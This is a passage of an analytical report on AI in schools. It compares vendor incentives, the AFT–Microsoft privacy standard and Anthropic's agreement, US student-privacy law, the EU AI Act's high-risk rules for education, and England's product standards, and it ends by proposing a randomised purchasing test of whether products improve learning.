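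Sellers of purpose-built tools also earn money when schools adopt and renew a product, whether or not students learn more, and they publish flattering evaluations of their own software. Eedi's comparison of knowledge tracing with chatbots favoured the kind of model Eedi has built. Some of Google's critics also sell products. Jiang quotes the heads of Securly, which sells online safety services to schools, and Brisk Teaching, whose AI tools run alongside Google's.

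The two markets also overlap. Khanmigo, a tutor from a non-profit, reaches classrooms partly because Microsoft, which sells a general chatbot, has paid since 2024 for American teachers to use it for free.

The companies differ more in power than in motive. The maker of an algebra tutor can exaggerate its results or offer a free trial, but it can't take away a district's search engine. A government can give a small seller comparable power, as New Mexico did when it required schools to test young children with Amira, a purpose-built reading program. Parents who objected had no more say over it than parents in Los Angeles had over Gemini.

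## What contracts and laws require of AI in schools

A district that keeps a company's software can use its contract to limit what the company does. Since September 2026, American districts have had a ready-made set of terms they can add to these contracts. The European Union has gone further by covering education in its AI law. The terms and the law both deal at length with students' data and safety, but schools also need to know whether any rule requires suppliers to show that students learn from their products.

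### The teachers' union standard

On 9 September 2026, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and its New York City branch announced an agreement with Microsoft on ten principles for AI in schools. AFT said it had acted "in the absence of any meaningful federal and state rules". The union's training academy, the National Academy for AI Instruction, signed the agreement, which is titled *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026). The academy depends on money from companies it may have to discipline, including Microsoft.

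| Principle | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1. Training | No training of AI models on student or educator data, except for safety tools |
| 2. Data collection | Only what the product needs; no biometrics or long-term profiling unless the district approves in writing |
| 3. Ownership | Schools and students own their prompts, files and outputs, and control deletion |
| 4. Human oversight | People can review what the AI decides; no companion-style features |
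| 5. Accountability | Outside security certificates, notice of data breaches, remedies |
| 6. Security | Encryption, access controls and yearly testing by outsiders |
| 7. Families | Plain-language guides to the products |
| 8. Equity | Accessible features and an independent study of how products work for different groups |
| 9. Changes and exit | Notice of major new features, a way to turn them off, and free export of data |
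| 10. After the contract | The bans on training and on selling data never expire |

The training ban covers prompts, uploaded files and records of behaviour, even after the company has removed the names, and it applies to data collected before the agreement. The exception lets the company improve tools that detect dangers such as self-harm or grooming.

A company may also use "telemetry" (technical usage data that no longer identifies anyone) to improve its products, but not to train a generative model. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, warns that removing names doesn't guarantee anonymity. In Sparks's example, an AI tool links a teacher's notes on dyslexia, a student's essay about a family fight on a trip to Maine, and another teacher's letter about a divorce after the trip. All three are classwork or teachers' writing, which the standard protects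 more strictly than telemetry, so the risk from telemetry alone is probably smaller.

The ban on companion features covers those that simulate friendship, foster emotional dependency, encourage students to disclose sensitive information, or are meant to hold a student's attention for longer than the learning task requires. The company must tell the district about unauthorised access to protected data within 72 hours of becoming aware of a confirmed or reasonably suspected breach, even if it is still investigating.

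A district with the terms in its contract can end the contract if the company fails to fix a serious violation, and can seek damages. The academy's powers are weaker. It must give the company reasonable time to fix the problem and take any disagreement to senior staff on both sides before it can remove the company from the standard and announce the removal. A company can also leave the standard with 60 days' notice, although this shouldn't release it from terms already in a district's contract.

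### How a district makes the terms binding

A district gets these contractual rights only if it asks for them. Since 1 November, any American district has been able to add the protections to a new or existing agreement without renegotiating the rest, according to Microsoft's fact sheet *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*. A Microsoft executive told Keierleber, in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*, that about two dozen districts had expressed interest by early December. That is about 0.2% of the roughly 13,000 school districts in the United States. The offer was only a month old, but protections that districts must request are likely to reach the least prepared ones last.

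Anthropic signed its privacy agreement with teachers unions in November. *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) reports that the terms will apply to the company's existing agreements with districts. But the National Academy for AI Instruction's text for Anthropic has the same opt-in wording as its text for Microsoft, so a district would be wise to get the terms in writing. KEYT notes that Anthropic bars under-18s from Claude, so its agreement mainly protects what teachers upload. According to Sparks, the company had warned in August that teachers who upload student work without further approval from their district might break federal privacy law.

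The standard applies only to generative AI products that companies design and market mainly for education. It excludes general-purpose search, office and workplace-assistance products, even when schools license them. It would presumably cover a classroom version of Copilot but might not cover the ordinary office version. It would not cover Google's AI summaries in Search, even if Google signed it. The standard therefore omits some of the general-purpose tools that worry critics most.

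### What the standard leaves out

Kelly Clancy, the New York parent who campaigns for a pause, told Keierleber that the standard was "a giant nothingburger" that did too little about learning and well-being. Josh Golin, who leads Fairplay, said the standard avoids the question of whether students should use AI at school at all, according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*.

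The complaint about well-being is only partly fair, since the standard bans companion features and requires procedures for conversations about suicide or violence. The complaint about learning is correct, since none of the ten principles requires evidence that students learn. The closest requirement is that each company fund an equity study within 12 months, which only the academy can enforce. Independent researchers will choose the study's questions, so they could measure learning, but they don't have to. The text still calls the standard "a seal of excellence", which a busy official could mistake for a judgment of how well a product teaches.

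Golin goes too far in claiming there is "no evidence" that AI products teach children effectively, given the trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone. The objection about enforcement is stronger, because under the contract each district has to find out for itself that a company misused data on the company's own servers. Fairplay wants laws that state attorneys general and families can enforce in court.

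Some of the privacy rules also make purpose-built tutors harder to build. The standard treats any profile that a product keeps between sessions as a "memory file", so a learner model would count as one. Students must be able to see the file, erase it and use the product without it. Letting students see it suits a tutoring system well, because a skillometer already shows them their estimated progress. But if a student erases the file, a tutor that had recorded ten bracket errors has to diagnose the student again.

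The training ban covers AI models of every kind. A company that sells a hybrid tutor under these terms could update its estimates of what a student knows to choose that student's next problem, since that is the service itself. It apparently could not use its customers' answers to train its knowledge-tracing network, which is how Eedi built its models, or to do its own research. A district could still study whether its students had learned, because it owns the data and can export it. None of these restrictions apply to classic tutors, since they contain no generative AI.

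### Student privacy law in the United States

The main federal law on student records is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974. If a company does work for a school and stays under the school's control, FERPA lets the school share records with it without asking each parent. Anthropic relies on this provision in its contract for schools, under which it acts as a "School Official".

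New York's 2014 Education Law 2-d adds duties for suppliers. A contractor with access to protected student data must have a detailed privacy plan and sign the district's Parents' Bill of Rights, according to the *Education Law 2-d Rider* (2026), a contract attachment. The law predates ChatGPT by eight years and regulates data regardless of how the software uses it. Ohio's newer requirement to adopt an AI policy applies to every district, but not to suppliers.

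The *2026 AI Guardrails Model Policy* (2026), a draft by the education advocacy group ExcelinEd, has no legal force, but other states may copy it. It would bar companies from training models on personal information but let them use de-identified student data to improve models if the district approved. Its privacy rules are looser than the union standard's, but they would make it easier to develop a learner model.

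FERPA, the New York law and the Ohio requirement don't cover whether students learn. The American law that comes closest to doing so is the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, which ties some federal money for struggling schools to programmes with evidence of results. A district that pays for a chatbot from its ordinary budget, or gets one free, doesn't have to meet that condition.

### Which school uses the EU counts as high-risk

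The EU's AI Act regulates a system according to what its supplier intends it to do. Media and Learning (2026) reproduces the part of the Act that lists four high-risk uses in education:

- deciding who gets into a school or course, or assigning students to one;
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning;
- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can access;
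- monitoring students for forbidden behaviour during tests.

Such systems are on the list because they can affect the course of a person's education and career, according to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page. An algorithm like the one that set England's A-level grades in 2020 would clearly be included. A tutoring system with a learner model probably would be too, because it evaluates what a student has learned and uses the result to choose the next problem.

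The Act exempts from the high-risk class some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do only a narrow preparatory task. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* sets out this exemption, which the supplier has to document. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and a running estimate of one student's skills looks very much like a profile. Having a teacher approve each decision doesn't exempt a system either, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, which analysed the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026.

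### Chatbots for homework under the Act

A student who asks an ordinary chatbot to explain 3(2x + 4) − 2 = 16 is not using it for any of the four listed purposes. The chatbot is therefore unlikely to be high-risk, even if it finishes the exercise and the student learns nothing. According to guidance from Ireland's Higher Education Authority (HEA, 2025), education software is not automatically high-risk, and lower-risk uses mainly carry duties to inform people. A chatbot's supplier must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, a duty that has applied since 2 August 2026 according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

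A supplier that sells a general-purpose model for marking essays takes on the high-risk duties if the marks count. Under the draft guidelines, as the newsletter p4sc4l explains, the supplier couldn't avoid those duties by ruling out high-risk use in its terms of service while advertising the product for education. A school that uses a general chatbot for marking against the supplier's stated purpose can itself become legally responsible as the provider.

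Tutor modes are harder to classify. Guided Learning gives quizzes and responds to the answers, which could count as evaluating and steering learning. The Act may therefore place heavier duties on a tutor that tracks what a student knows than on a plain chatbot that gives answers. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent unfair decisions about students, but it does little to reduce overreliance on AI.

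### What suppliers must show, and when

Under the EU AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems will have to assess and reduce risks, check their data for bias, keep technical records, design for human oversight and run a quality-management system. DTU's *EU Legislation*, a university summary of the Act, includes several of these requirements. For high-risk uses in education, suppliers assess their own compliance, without an outside inspector. They must also state how accurate the system is. For a learner model, that might mean how well it predicts a student's next answer. Accurate predictions don't show that students learned more, and the Act doesn't require a trial to find out whether they did.

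These protections for schools were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus delayed them until 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Products already on sale by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems that public authorities use must comply by a later final deadline.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Suppliers that follow these standards can presume they comply with the law. The bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By that update, they had published one standard, on quality management. A European school that buys an AI marking tool in 2027 can still put duties similar to the law's in its contract.

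### England's product standards

England's Department for Education publishes product standards for generative AI in schools. The first version, in January 2025, dealt mainly with harmful content, monitoring, security, privacy and copyright. In January 2026 the department added standards on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. The standards are guidance, so a supplier doesn't break the law just by ignoring them, but schools have separate legal duties on child safety and data protection.

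England's standards come closest of these instruments to a rule about learning. Under their section on cognitive development, products should encourage students to think for themselves instead of giving them full answers straight away. This addresses the harm that GPT Base did in Turkey. But the results for GPT Tutor and Cao's experiment suggest that withholding answers doesn't guarantee more learning, so a rule about how a tutor behaves is a weak substitute for measuring what students can do afterwards.

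### A purchasing test for learning

Districts will seldom find good evidence ready-made. Gaines (2026), in *Schools are experimenting with AI with little evidence or policy*, describes research on how AI can help students as extremely limited. A purchasing test could fill some of that gap by requiring:

1. **A fair comparison.** Some classes, chosen by chance, use the product, and the others use what the school would otherwise have, such as the existing software or a free chatbot.
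2. **An exam without AI.** Students take it some weeks after the last session, and the seller doesn't write it.
3. **Results for everyone.** The analysis includes students who barely used the product, not only the keenest users.
4. **Separate checks for fairness.** The district compares gains for weaker students and English learners, and submits the same work under different names to see whether the feedback changes.
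5. **A check of any claim to adapt.** The seller shows that its estimates predict students' next answers better than a trivial rule does, and that changing a student's record changes the teaching.

The main obstacle is the number of students a trial needs. As a rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 divided by the square of the effect size for a good chance of detecting the effect. That means 400 students per group for a gain of 0.2, and about 3,300 for a gain of 0.07, roughly what Khan Academy with Khanmigo produced in a term in Tennessee. Assigning whole classes requires even more students, because classmates tend to have similar results. Few districts could do this alone, but a state or a group of districts could run one trial and share the results.

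Free products would also have to be tested before an administrator turns them on. Because companies replace their models often, the contract should specify when to test again. The union standard already requires notice of material changes to how a product's AI operates, so a district that has adopted it could retest when it receives that notice.
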